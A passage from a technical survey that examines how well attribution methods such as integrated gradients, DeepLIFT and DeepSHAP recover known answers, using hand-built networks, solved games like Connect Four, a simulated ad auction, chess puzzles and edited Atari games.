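Precision is low if much of the total score falls on the background, and recall is low if the colored pixels get low scores. A method passes if *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, is at least 0.5.

A network like this would ignore any unfamiliar color, but trained networks often respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. To imitate that, Zhang and colleagues added channels that switch on for every color, including black, except the background and the four patch colors. They connected these channels to the counting layers at random.

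| Method | Baseline | Pixels compared | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Black | All | No |
| Integrated gradients | Background gray | All | Yes |
| Occlusion | Black | All | No |
| Occlusion | Background gray | All | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Black | All, ignoring sign | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Black | Only those for, or only those against | No |

The two baselines look almost identical, but integrated gradients passes with the gray one and fails with the black one. With the black baseline, it gives background pixels scores that vary at random between positive and negative. Those scores are not necessarily wrong. Changing a background pixel from black to gray switches off the extra channels, which changes the output, so a complete method has to credit the background with that change. The known answer of zero assumes a gray baseline. The failure comes from choosing a baseline that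 the network handles badly, and is not evidence that integrated gradients scores the comparison with that baseline incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSHAP rather than DeepLIFT itself, but with one baseline DeepSHAP has nothing to average, so its scores are in effect DeepLIFT-style scores. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the method, but they ran it only with the black baseline and scored the probability instead of the logit, and either choice could have contributed to the sign errors.

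Among the other methods, LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed or failed depending on which software drew the segments. Three methods that highlight only supporting evidence passed when the comparison covered only the winning color.

Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did much better on a simpler network, which counts white pixels on black and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Black is the right baseline there, and both methods matched the known answer almost perfectly on nearly all images. However, the known answer marks the pixels the network counts, whereas the scores from a complete method must add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. If an image has 100 white pixels, the output is 10, and integrated gradients gives each white pixel 0.1, which scaling turns into 1, a perfect match. If there are 90 white pixels, the output is 0, the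 same as for a black image, so every exact score is 0 although the network counted all 90.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to small networks that each do one thing, much as programmers test software one function at a time. One network's output depends on inputs whose value is zero, such as the heart rate of a patient whose heart has stopped. Lee and colleagues expect a good method to give such an input a nonzero score. With an all-zeros baseline, however, this input equals its baseline value, so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have to give it a score of zero. The score that a test's designer considers correct can therefore conflict with the baseline. These small tests are also useful for catching programming errors, and Lee and colleagues report that theirs revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

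### Checking the masking tests

Because they knew the right answer, Zhang and colleagues could also check the masking tests. They ranked eight attribution methods by F1 and by each of three masking tests, then measured the rank correlation between the F1 ranking and each of the others. The three tests were insertion, deletion and *Sensitivity-N*, which hides random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes in line with the sum of their scores.

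| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra channels | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The masks were black, which activates the extra channels. As a result, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking on the network that reacts to unfamiliar colors.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The rankings in the paper's appendix give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the extra channels and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without them, which differ from the published figures. The F1 rankings also use different known answers, since the first row counts only the winning color and the second counts all four. With eight methods, the rank correlation between two random orderings has a standard deviation of 0.38. All three tests still do better without the extra channels on both sets of figures,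 as one would expect if unfamiliar inputs mislead them.

### Inputs that cancel noise

A designed model can also have a known answer that researchers disagree about. The controller that subtracted promotional sales from its forecast used a suppressor variable, an input that improves the output although it has no statistical relation to the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two inputs. The target *z* is either 1 or −1, equally often. A noisy sensor records the target plus some noise η, and a second sensor records only the noise:

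$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of the first input alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. The second input alone does no better than chance, but the two together always give the right answer.

Suppose the target is 1 and the noise is 3, so the inputs are 4 and 3. Against a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives them 4 and −3. DeepLIFT and Shapley values give the same scores, because the model is linear. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula for integrated gradients that contains squared inputs. In a linear model the score is just the weight times the change, but their point that the suppressor usually gets a nonzero score still holds.)

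A suppressor can even rank first. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation *c*, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative input's.

Wilming and colleagues argue that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that definition, the second sensor should score zero, a test that the gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all fail. The *pattern* method passes because it scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, and the noise does not covary with *z*. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), uses the same definition and finds that many popular methods perform poorly.

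But the score of −3 correctly describes the model, as with the promotion input. Setting the second input to zero and leaving the first at 4 raises the output from 1 to 4. The input also matters to the task, since accuracy drops from 100% to 84% without it.

But scoring by covariance can misdescribe the model. One version of the stock controller used only last week's sales, which nearly always moved with the forecast. The forecast therefore covaries with the order, and *pattern* would assign importance to it although the network never uses it. So a benchmark that counts suppressor scores as errors tests whether a method describes the data, and a poor result on it is not evidence that integrated gradients or DeepLIFT misdescribes the network.

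### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In trained networks, a feature might also score highly just because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent, light-colored watermark. They trained networks in three settings:

- *Confounded*: the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helps to tell them apart.
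- *Balanced*: it is on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carries no information.
- *No watermark*: it never appears in training.

The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on images like those they were trained on, but only 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every test set. So only the confounded networks had learned to rely on the watermark.

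Clark and colleagues then ran every test image with and without the watermark and computed how much of the attribution fell on it:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it in all three settings, even for networks trained without any watermarked images. If the scores reflected what the networks had learned, the ratio would have been much higher for the confounded networks. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Deconvolution passes back only positive values.

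| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, ε version | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ version | 54% | 3% |
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |

DeepLIFT was not among the methods. For comparison, the watermark's presence explains 39% of the variation for a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

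For integrated gradients, much of this probably comes from the default baseline of zero, which here means black. A light watermark moves pixels away from black, so their scores tend to grow. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted color codes, so that zero meant white. The pictures looked the same, but the watermark was closer to the baseline. The watermark then lowered the ratio for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced settings and made no visible difference in the third. In a second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, brightening an image increased the share of the score that went to its lightness values, regardless of what the network had learned about lightness.

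Clark and colleagues' design does not establish their conclusion that the scores are largely independent of the model, because they did not measure how much each network's output depended on the watermark. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced images, so the watermark affected their outputs and a high score for it may have been correct. Taking absolute values also hides differences in total effect. Ten pixels scoring 1 and ten scoring −1 have the same average absolute score as twenty pixels scoring 1, but the total effect is 0 in the first case and 20 in the second. A more direct test would use the unmarked photograph as the baseline. Only the watermarked pixels would then differ from the baseline, and by completeness their scores would add up to the watermark's effect on the output.

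A watermark highlighted on an attribution map is not by itself evidence that the network learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues point out that important objects in Atari games often contrast sharply with a plain background, so a map that highlights the ball may look right whether or not the agent relies on the ball. Attributions for a controller that reads numbers have a similar problem, because an input far from its baseline tends to get a large score.

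### A game console with gradients

The hand-built networks are simple compared with most systems that people want to explain. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) uses the Atari 2600 game console, a complicated system that engineers understand completely. The paper presents two programs that reproduce the console's processor, memory and graphics chip and run the original game cartridges. On all 64 games tested, the programs' memory and screen output matched those of DeepMind's reference emulator exactly. The comparison covered 30 frames for memory and 60 for the screen after each game had started.

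A console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, so its ordinary gradients are zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues add substitute gradients without changing what the console computes. Take an instruction that skips ahead by δ bytes if a flag is set. They also compute a smooth version of the skip, δ · σ(αz), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *z* is 1 if the flag is set and −1 if not, and α sets how steep the curve is. They then combine the two:

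$$\text{value} = \text{smooth} + \text{stop}(\text{exact} - \text{smooth})$$

Here "stop" makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The smooth parts cancel in the forward pass, which leaves the exact result. The backward pass differentiates only the smooth part outside the bracket, so it gives a *surrogate gradient*, the gradient of a different function from the one the console computes.

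The surrogate gradient depends on α, which has no effect on the console's behavior. For a skip of 10 bytes with the flag set, the slope with respect to *z* is 2.1 if α is 2 but only 0.15 if α is 6. The completeness of integrated gradients depends on using the function's own gradient. Changing the flag from unset to set moves the program by 10 bytes, but integrating the surrogate gradient gives 7.6 for α = 2 and 9.95 for α = 6.

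Maier and colleagues checked their gradients on one known path in Space Invaders, from the joystick to the screen, where pushing right moves the player's cannon right. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number, so a naive attribution would suggest that the joystick has no effect. When they replaced the cannon's position with a smooth version that blends neighboring positions, 100% of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. The gradient for moving the cannon right was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and zero for up and down.

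The study shows that surrogate gradients can recover a known connection, at least when researchers smooth the right step. Maier and colleagues smoothed the cannon's position, so it is not surprising that the gradient fell on the cannon. They call the study a proof of concept. They did not rank attribution methods or study a trained agent.

The known mechanism is the console's wiring, which turns joystick movements into pictures. It does not show which parts of those pictures an agent uses to choose its joystick movements. Finding that out requires experiments on the agent, such as changing the game while it plays.

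### From a designed network to a trained one

Zhang and colleagues note that one failure on a designed network refutes the claim that a method works on every network of a certain kind, but no number of passes can confirm it. People who explain a policy want to know only whether the scores are right for the one network they trained. None of the designed networks here is a policy, so a method that passes or fails on them may not do the same on a policy.

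A failure may be due to the model's hand-built design. For example, if a detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) is tested with the gray background as the baseline, the three color values change by 235, 107 and 20 along the path, a total of 362. The detector responds only in the last 1/362 of the path. If integrated gradients uses 100 evenly spaced steps, only the last step falls in that stretch, and it gets more than three times its proper weight. A trained network that does not need to tell one shade from the next would be easier to integrate.

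A method's success on a constructed model may also not carry over to a trained one. Training usually only approximates the designed function, and as the ripple example showed, integrated gradients can change a lot when the output barely changes. DeepLIFT's scores can differ even between two networks that compute exactly the same function.

Lee and colleagues provide trained versions of their networks along with the designed ones. If a method does well on a designed network and badly on its trained version, the method may have failed, or the trained network may have learned to use other inputs. To find out which, one has to change the trained network's inputs and measure how its output changes.

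## Games and auctions whose solution is known

The designed networks had known weights, but none of them was an agent. Nobody can tell from a trained agent's weights which features it uses, so researchers use its task to work out which features should matter. The rules of Connect Four determine which pieces make a move win. In a simulated ad auction, a formula in the program sets how likely a customer is to buy. These tests assume that an agent that plays well must be using the features the solution requires, so a good attribution method should give those features the highest scores.

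### Connect Four with hidden colors

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The game is solved, and with perfect play the first player wins on move 41. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained neural networks to play it and used the networks to test attribution methods in two ways.

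The network reads three grids, one for the red pieces, one for the blue pieces and one that shows which cells are free. To hide a piece's color, Wäldchen and colleagues set its entry in the color grids to zero. The third grid stays the same, so the agent still knows which cells are full and can make a legal move. They hid random colors during training, so that a masked board would not be an off-distribution input, and trained three agents that differ in how much they hid:

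| Agent | Colors hidden in training | Optimal moves found in a perfect game (of 41) | Win rate against a search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI | None | 39 | 0.94 |
| PI-50 | Up to half | 39 | 0.66 |
| PI-100 | Up to all | 29 | 0.47 |

The search program simulates 1,000 games to choose its moves. FI is the strongest agent on a full board, but its play gets closer to random as colors disappear. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore compared the attribution methods on PI-50.

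#### Finding the winning line

The first test uses 500 final boards from games the agent played against itself, all boards on which it gave the winning move a probability of at least 90%. The known answer is the set of pieces that form a line of four with that move. This set usually has three pieces, but it has more if the move completes several lines. A method's score on a board is the number of its three top-ranked pieces that belong to the set. On a board with 20 pieces, three of them in the set, a random ranking would get at least two of three right less than 5% of the time.

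The methods were DeepSHAP, the plain gradient, LRP and four others:

- *Guided backpropagation* computes a gradient but drops negative signals on the way back through the ReLUs.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
- *Deep Taylor* is a relative of LRP.
- *FW*, which takes its name from the Frank-Wolfe optimization algorithm, searches for a small set of colors that keeps the probability of the chosen move close to its value on the full board.

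Wäldchen and colleagues did not enter integrated gradients.

They also estimated Shapley values directly, by revealing the colors in random order and recording how much each color changed the probability of the chosen move. DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, the gradient and LRP all found the winning pieces much more often than these sampled Shapley values. DeepSHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but closely approximating the sampled values can't explain its success here.

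Sampling error is not the cause either, because with about 26,500 random orders, the standard error of each score is at most 0.006. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that training did too little to make the agent spread its probability evenly when it sees few colors and no move is clearly best. PI-100's output was essentially random on many boards with more than half the colors hidden. Boards with that many hidden colors make up about half of the calculation, because a given piece is equally likely to take any position in a random order.

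Partial Shapley values leave those boards out by using only the orders in which at least half the colors are visible when the piece's turn comes. They did better, finding at least two correct pieces on at least 75% of the boards, but they no longer satisfy completeness. The proposed reason therefore applies more to the full Shapley values than to the partial ones.

Full Shapley values can score low on this test and still be correct. Their average includes boards with few visible colors, so if the network responds erratically to those boards, the values should reflect it. The test compares them with the winning line, which concerns only the full board.

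#### The tournament

In the second test, the methods played against each other. Before each move, a method explained the move that PI-50 would make on the full board. PI-50 then saw only the half of the colors that the method ranked highest, and drew its actual move from the resulting probabilities. Each pairing played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. Wäldchen and colleagues give the win rates in their conference slides. These are the results of the three best methods:

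| Opponent | DeepSHAP | Guided backpropagation | FW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.294 |
| DeepSHAP | – | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.498 | – | 0.503 |
| FW | 0.499 | 0.496 | – |
| Gradient | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Deep Taylor | 0.567 | 0.616 | 0.586 |
| LRP | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.604 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.742 | 0.765 | 0.742 |
| Random scores | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.848 |

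With 1,000 games, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.016, so the top three are indistinguishable. Their lead over the plain gradient is too large to be chance.

The tournament is more trustworthy than most masking tests because the agent saw the masks in training, but it only checks which pieces are in the top half. Both tests use the absolute values of the scores, so neither can detect a wrong sign. DeepSHAP often gave scores with the wrong sign on the hand-built color-counting network.

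DeepSHAP's good results do not carry over to integrated gradients. The two methods are certain to agree only in special cases, such as a network with one nonlinear layer, and this network has nine. Integrated gradients would also average gradients over boards on which every piece is, say, 30% red, and PI-50 was never trained on such boards. This could matter, because FW's search also passes through fractional colors. The network almost always chose the right move with the fractional colors that FW found, but sometimes chose a different one once they were rounded to fully visible or fully hidden. An all-zeros baseline would also be outside PI-50's training data, since it hides every color and training never hid more than half.

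#### A newer study of the same kind

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, describes methods that include DeepLIFT and uses Breakthrough, a game in which the first player to get a piece across the board wins. In one check, he goes back four moves from the end of a game and looks at the score of the piece that secured the win. In another, he removes the piece that a method ranks highest or lowest and measures how often the agent still wins. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, he and Yngvi Björnsson conclude that the more applicable methods give insight into how important the pieces are.

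The winning piece is a weaker known answer than the line in Connect Four because it is identified only in hindsight. Four moves before the end, another piece might have won just as well, so the network could have been right to value that piece more highly.

### A simulated ad auction

While a page loads, websites auction the chance to show an ad on it. AuctionGym is an open-source simulator of these auctions. In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Explaining AuctionGym Policies with Gradient Based Attribution Algorithms*, Chrysopoulos (2023) applied DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP to bidding agents trained in the simulator.

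Each auction starts with a *context*, a list of random numbers that describes the opportunity. The agent estimates how likely each ad in its catalogue is to lead to a *conversion*, such as a click or a sale. It picks the ad with the highest expected gain, which is the ad's value times that probability, and a small policy network then decides how much to bid. The highest bidder pays its own bid. The true conversion probability of ad *a* in context *x* is a logistic function,

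$$p_a(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi_a \cdot x + \beta_a)}}$$

and the simulator's parameters $\phi_a$ show how strongly each input affects it. The agents never see the last fifth of the inputs.

#### Replacing the choice of ad

The agent chooses its ad with an *argmax*, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. The argmax has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a gradient method cannot attribute the bid to the context. Chrysopoulos tried two replacements for the argmax.

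One approach passes along the largest expected gain (a *max*), which changes smoothly with the context, and divides it by the ad's value to recover the probability. It treats the chosen ad's value as a constant, so if an ad worth 4 wins at the baseline and an ad worth 10 wins today, the jump in value can affect the bid, but no input gets credit for it.

The other version computes the bid with the argmax but uses the gradient of a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, in the backward pass. This is a surrogate gradient, like the ones in the differentiable Atari console. It brought the sum of the scores closer to the actual change in output, reducing the error from as much as 0.1 to around 0.01. But its rankings did clearly worse when Chrysopoulos tested them against the agents' bids, so he used the max for the main experiments.

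In both versions he also turned off the agent's random exploration when choosing ads, which changed the chosen ad in 3% to 4% of cases, so the scores describe a modified copy of the agent.

#### Comparing the three methods

The simulator's parameters show which inputs affect conversions, but not which ones should affect the bid. Chrysopoulos therefore used a masking test for the whole agent. He altered one input at a time, ranked the inputs by the average change in the original agent's bid, and compared this ranking with each method's ranking by average absolute score. DeepLIFT did best on average. DeepSHAP with ten baselines did poorly, and integrated gradients took longer to run but gave no improvement. This comparison does not show which of the three methods comes closest to a known answer. Chrysopoulos adds that the comparison concerns rankings averaged over thousands of contexts and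 does not indicate how well DeepLIFT explains a single bid.

The best bid would also have been known if the auction had made the winner pay the second-highest bid. Under that rule, the best bid equals the expected gain, which is the ad's value times $p_a(x)$ for agents that see the whole context.

The running times, for explaining three agents on ordinary processors, were:

| Method | 1,000 contexts | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
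|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 8.4 s | 8.5 s | 9.1 s | 10.6 s |
| Integrated gradients | 59 s | 5 min | 15 min | 65 min |
| DeepSHAP, 10 baselines | 10.5 s | 16 s | 40 s | 7.2 min |
| DeepSHAP, 100 baselines | 7.1 min | 61 min | 390 min | – |

DeepLIFT should be faster than integrated gradients, since it needs only one backward pass. But the gap in the table is partly due to the software or the computer. Ten times as many contexts should take integrated gradients about ten times as long, but they took 66 times as long. Chrysopoulos reports that the longer times varied between runs, and that other implementations of DeepSHAP might scale better.

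#### Accuracy against the simulator's parameters

Chrysopoulos compared only DeepLIFT with the known parameters, and only for the part of the agent that estimates conversions. His main measure, *total ordering*, is the share of positions at which two rankings have the same input. He also used top-*k* overlap. DeepLIFT identified the most important inputs well, even from small samples of contexts. It recovered the complete order less accurately as the number of inputs grew from 5 to 50, and more contexts helped only slightly.

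Part of that decline comes from the measure. A random ranking matches one position on average, whatever its length, so it scores 0.2 with 5 inputs but 0.02 with 50. Total ordering also penalizes small errors heavily. If the true order is A, B, C, D, E and a method returns B, A, D, C, E, it scores only 0.2, although the rank correlation is 0.8.

The bigger limitation is that the conversion model is itself a logistic regression. With fitted weights $w_i$ and $h = w \cdot x + b$, DeepLIFT gives input *i* the score

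$$C_i = w_i\,\Delta x_i \cdot \frac{\Delta p}{\Delta h}$$

The last factor is the same for every input. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT because the model has only one nonlinear unit. If all inputs have the same distribution and the baseline is their mean, averaging over enough contexts ranks the inputs by the size of their weights. DeepLIFT therefore recovers the simulator's order if the regression has learned it.

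Suppose the true parameters are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.9, and the fitted weights are 1.8, −0.8 and 0.9. DeepLIFT will rank the third input above the second, which is correct for the fitted model but counts as an error in the test. Chrysopoulos acknowledges that errors in the fitted model carry over into the comparison. For this model, those errors and the limited number of contexts are the only possible sources of error in the ranking, so the test measures the accuracy of the regression more than that of DeepLIFT.

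#### Inputs, baselines and catalogue size

For the bid, agreement between DeepLIFT's full ranking of the inputs and the masking test's ranking also fell as inputs were added, while the top-*k* overlap fell less. When many inputs have similar effects, their order in both rankings can be due to chance.

Chrysopoulos tried two baselines, the true mean of the inputs and their sample average, and the choice affected the results. With the true mean, larger samples consistently improved the worst results. This sensitivity to the baseline is surprising, because the average of 10,000 draws typically differs from the true mean by only 1% of a standard deviation. Perhaps two ads are nearly tied at the mean context, so that a tiny shift changes which one the agent picks there. The random element in the bids may also have contributed.

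Increasing the catalogue from the default 12 ads to 30 caused a more serious problem. Training did not settle for two of the three agents, even with five times as much data per round. DeepLIFT's rankings agreed with the masking test noticeably better for the third agent, the only one with a stable policy. A bad policy also depends on its inputs in some definite way, so this result does not necessarily mean that attribution works only on good agents. The unstable agents probably still chose their ads quite randomly, and the edited copy leaves that randomness out, so it resembled them less.

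### Chess puzzles with expert answers

When a game's rules do not determine which pieces are important, researchers can ask strong players. For *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a piece counted as important if at least two marked it. The paper's method, SARFA, reached an AUROC of 0.92 at distinguishing important pieces from the rest, higher than two earlier methods, by Greydanus and co-authors and by Iyer and co-authors.

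All three methods remove pieces from the board and measure the change in the engine's evaluation. Puri and colleagues could not have included integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, because the engine, Stockfish 10, is a search program without usable gradients.

Forty club-level players also attempted puzzles with and without the maps. They got 57% right with no map, 72% with SARFA's, and 41% and 25% with the other two. SARFA's maps evidently point toward the solution, but a map can do that without showing how the engine found it.

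Experts are also a less reliable source than the rules of a game. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked 15 titled players which of two explanations better accounted for an advantage. Two players who saw the same question agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Marking pieces in a puzzle with one solution is easier, so agreement there may be higher. Press and Golubev score explanations by whether their chess ideas carry over to new positions, and state that this does not measure whether the explanations reproduce the engine's reasoning. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) also scores pieces by removing them, but illustrates its results with examples instead of testing them against marked pieces.

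### Does a competent agent use what the solution requires?

Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, argues that explaining a strategy close enough to optimal can characterize the game itself, but he defines separate measures for the game and for an individual AI. For the game, he hides a feature and calculates the return still achievable without it. This measures what the task requires, which may differ from what a particular agent depends on.

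The Connect Four results show that a set of colors can keep the agent playing well without containing the winning line. PI-50 is competent on the final boards, where it finds a winning move in 99% of cases. FW searches for colors that are enough to make PI-50 choose its move, and it often found pieces that indicated the right move for a reason other than the winning line. It identified fewer winning pieces than the partial Shapley values did, yet it tied for first place in the tournament.

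This can happen when a single column both completes the agent's own line and blocks the opponent's. An agent that has learned to block will play there and win. A correct attribution would highlight the opponent's three pieces and score zero out of three on the test.

Two models can perform equally well on a solved game and still use their inputs differently. FI and PI-50 both found 39 of the 41 optimal moves, but one won 94% of its games against the search program and the other won 66%, so they must be computing different functions.

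*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) extracts patterns of stones from a network that judges who is winning at Go, and some of the results did not match the judgment of human experts. In two games, the experts could not work out why a pattern of three stones should be an advantage. In another, the scores implied that a black stone had little value, but the experts considered it valuable. The network may have detected something the experts missed, it may have misjudged the position, or the method may have described the network wrongly.

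An agent's correct play is stronger evidence of which features it uses when it has to distinguish two boards that differ in a single feature. If it plays the winning column on one board, and correctly plays elsewhere when only the color of one piece in the line is changed, its choice must depend on that piece. Good play on 500 unrelated boards proves less, because several cues may indicate the same move on each board. In Connect Four, recoloring one piece upsets the balance in the number of pieces each player has, so an experimenter would have to swap it with an opponent's piece. A correct response would then prove only that the agent uses at least one of the two pieces.

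When the scores do not match the known answer, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Possible reason | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution is wrong | A piece that has no effect on the move ranks first | Hide its color and see whether the move's probability changes |
| The agent uses another cue | It plays the winning column in order to block | Hide the opponent's pieces instead |
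| The explained model is not the agent | A max replaces the argmax in the bidding agent | Compare the outputs of both on the same inputs |
| The answer is incomplete | Experts mark pieces, but an empty square also matters | Ask more experts, or work the answer out from the rules |

The same reasons apply to agents that manage portfolios or schedule jobs, whose best decisions a solver can compute.

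A match can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may accept a map because it shows the features they would have used, even if the network used others. For the agent that wins by blocking, a method that wrongly highlighted the agent's own line would score three out of three.

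## Changing what a running agent sees

In Connect Four, one column can both complete an agent's line and block the opponent's. An agent that plays there to block makes the same move as one that plays there to win. If we hide the colors of the opponent's three pieces, the blocking agent will probably play somewhere else. If we hide the colors of its own three instead, it still plays that column. In an *intervention* like this, we change one thing, leave the rest alone and record what the agent does next. This gives a known answer about the trained agent itself, which neither a hand-built network nor a solved game can provide.

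### From a score to a prediction

We can test an attribution score by using it to predict the effect of a particular change. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, returning an input to its baseline lowers the output by exactly that input's score. In other models, the score and the drop can differ. Integrated gradients attributed 5.71 pallets of the truck's order to the first shop, but setting that shop's need to zero lowers the order by only 4. Predictions about ranks are more reliable. An input that ranks first should usually move the output more than one that ranks last, and an input that scores near zero in every state should hardly move it at all.

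The experimenter also has to decide whether to change the stock reading or the stock itself. The original stock controller orders the forecast minus the stock. On the day with a forecast of 100 and a stock of 30, if we falsify the reading to 60, the controller orders 40, and the warehouse has 70 units for 100 customers. If a truck instead delivers 30 more units, the controller also orders 40, but the warehouse has 100 units and turns nobody away. Both changes show that the order depends on the stock, but only the falsified reading shows how much the information helps the controller, because the delivery also changes the task.

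How long the false readings last also matters. A false reading on one day affects one decision, but a month of them leads the controller into stock levels it would never have reached on its own, and its behavior there may have little to do with the decision we wanted to explain.

### Editing Atari games

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, so the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks at once. Saliency maps of such agents tend to highlight the tunnel, and people have concluded that the agents aim at it.

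*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers test conclusions like this. Among 90 papers, it found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated a bright region as the thing the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behavior. Only three came with any further experiment, and one of those only collected more maps. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent shot at a diver because it had mistaken the diver for an enemy.

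They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior follows, so that an experiment can refute the claim. For Breakout, a claim might be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball toward the tunnel. If that is right, moving the tunnel should move the bright region with it.

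Atrey and colleagues changed what the agent sees by editing the game itself. They used a rewritten version of the Atari games in which the position of every object can be set, and the game then draws the new screen. Blurring a patch of the screen would be a poor test, because it changes the pixels without changing the game and can produce a picture that the game could never draw. Editing the game avoids impossible pictures but can still change too much at once. For instance, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

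They trained one agent per game and made three kinds of map for each edited state:

- *Jacobian* maps show the gradient of the network's logits with respect to each pixel.
- *Perturbation* maps blur a small region and show how much the policy changes.
- *Object* maps paint over one object with the background color and show how much the Q-values change.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were not among them. The Jacobian map is the most similar of them, but it uses the gradient only at the current screen, so its results may not apply to either method.

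#### The tunnel

When the researchers mirrored the wall, the new tunnel was not salient in the way the old one had been. Mirroring the ball and the paddle as well did not restore the pattern. Sliding the bricks sideways made the tunnel more salient on the right and less salient on the left. The tunnel's salience depended heavily on its position on the screen, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

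This refutes the human explanation but not necessarily the maps. A network can treat the left and right sides of the screen differently, and an agent that always digs on the same side may never have seen the mirrored wall in training. If the agent responds differently to the tunnel in the two places, an accurate map must differ too. Checking the maps would require measuring how much the agent's action depends on the tunnel in each place.

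#### The score display

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man. The agent's maps highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player's own figure, although the display has no effect on the game. To find out whether the agent used the display, Atrey and colleagues reset it to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

Each change altered the reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, mostly because the agent died earlier. Since the display affects only what the agent sees, this is strong evidence that the agent depends on it and that the maps correctly highlighted it. But the maps did not show how harmful each change would be. The display was about equally bright in the maps under all four changes, and for the object maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.041 to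 0.274. This is unsurprising because a map describes the network's output on one screen, while the reward depends on hundreds of decisions in a row.

#### The enemies

When the researchers moved the five enemies in Amidar closer or farther away, the enemies' distance had almost no correlation with their brightness (−0.063 to 0.039). This weakens the impression that enemies light up as they approach because the agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. One enemy fit that impression over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, with a correlation of −0.275, but its correlation shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved it. The pattern in ordinary play must have had another source, such as where that enemy tends to be when it is close.

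The experiment measured the brightness of the enemies and not the agent's moves, so it does not show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. If the agent does turn away from them, the maps left out something important; otherwise the maps were right.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. Their experiments support this conclusion for the claims people make about agents, but provide much less evidence about whether a map correctly describes the network's output, which is the question for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

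### Integrated gradients against measured effects

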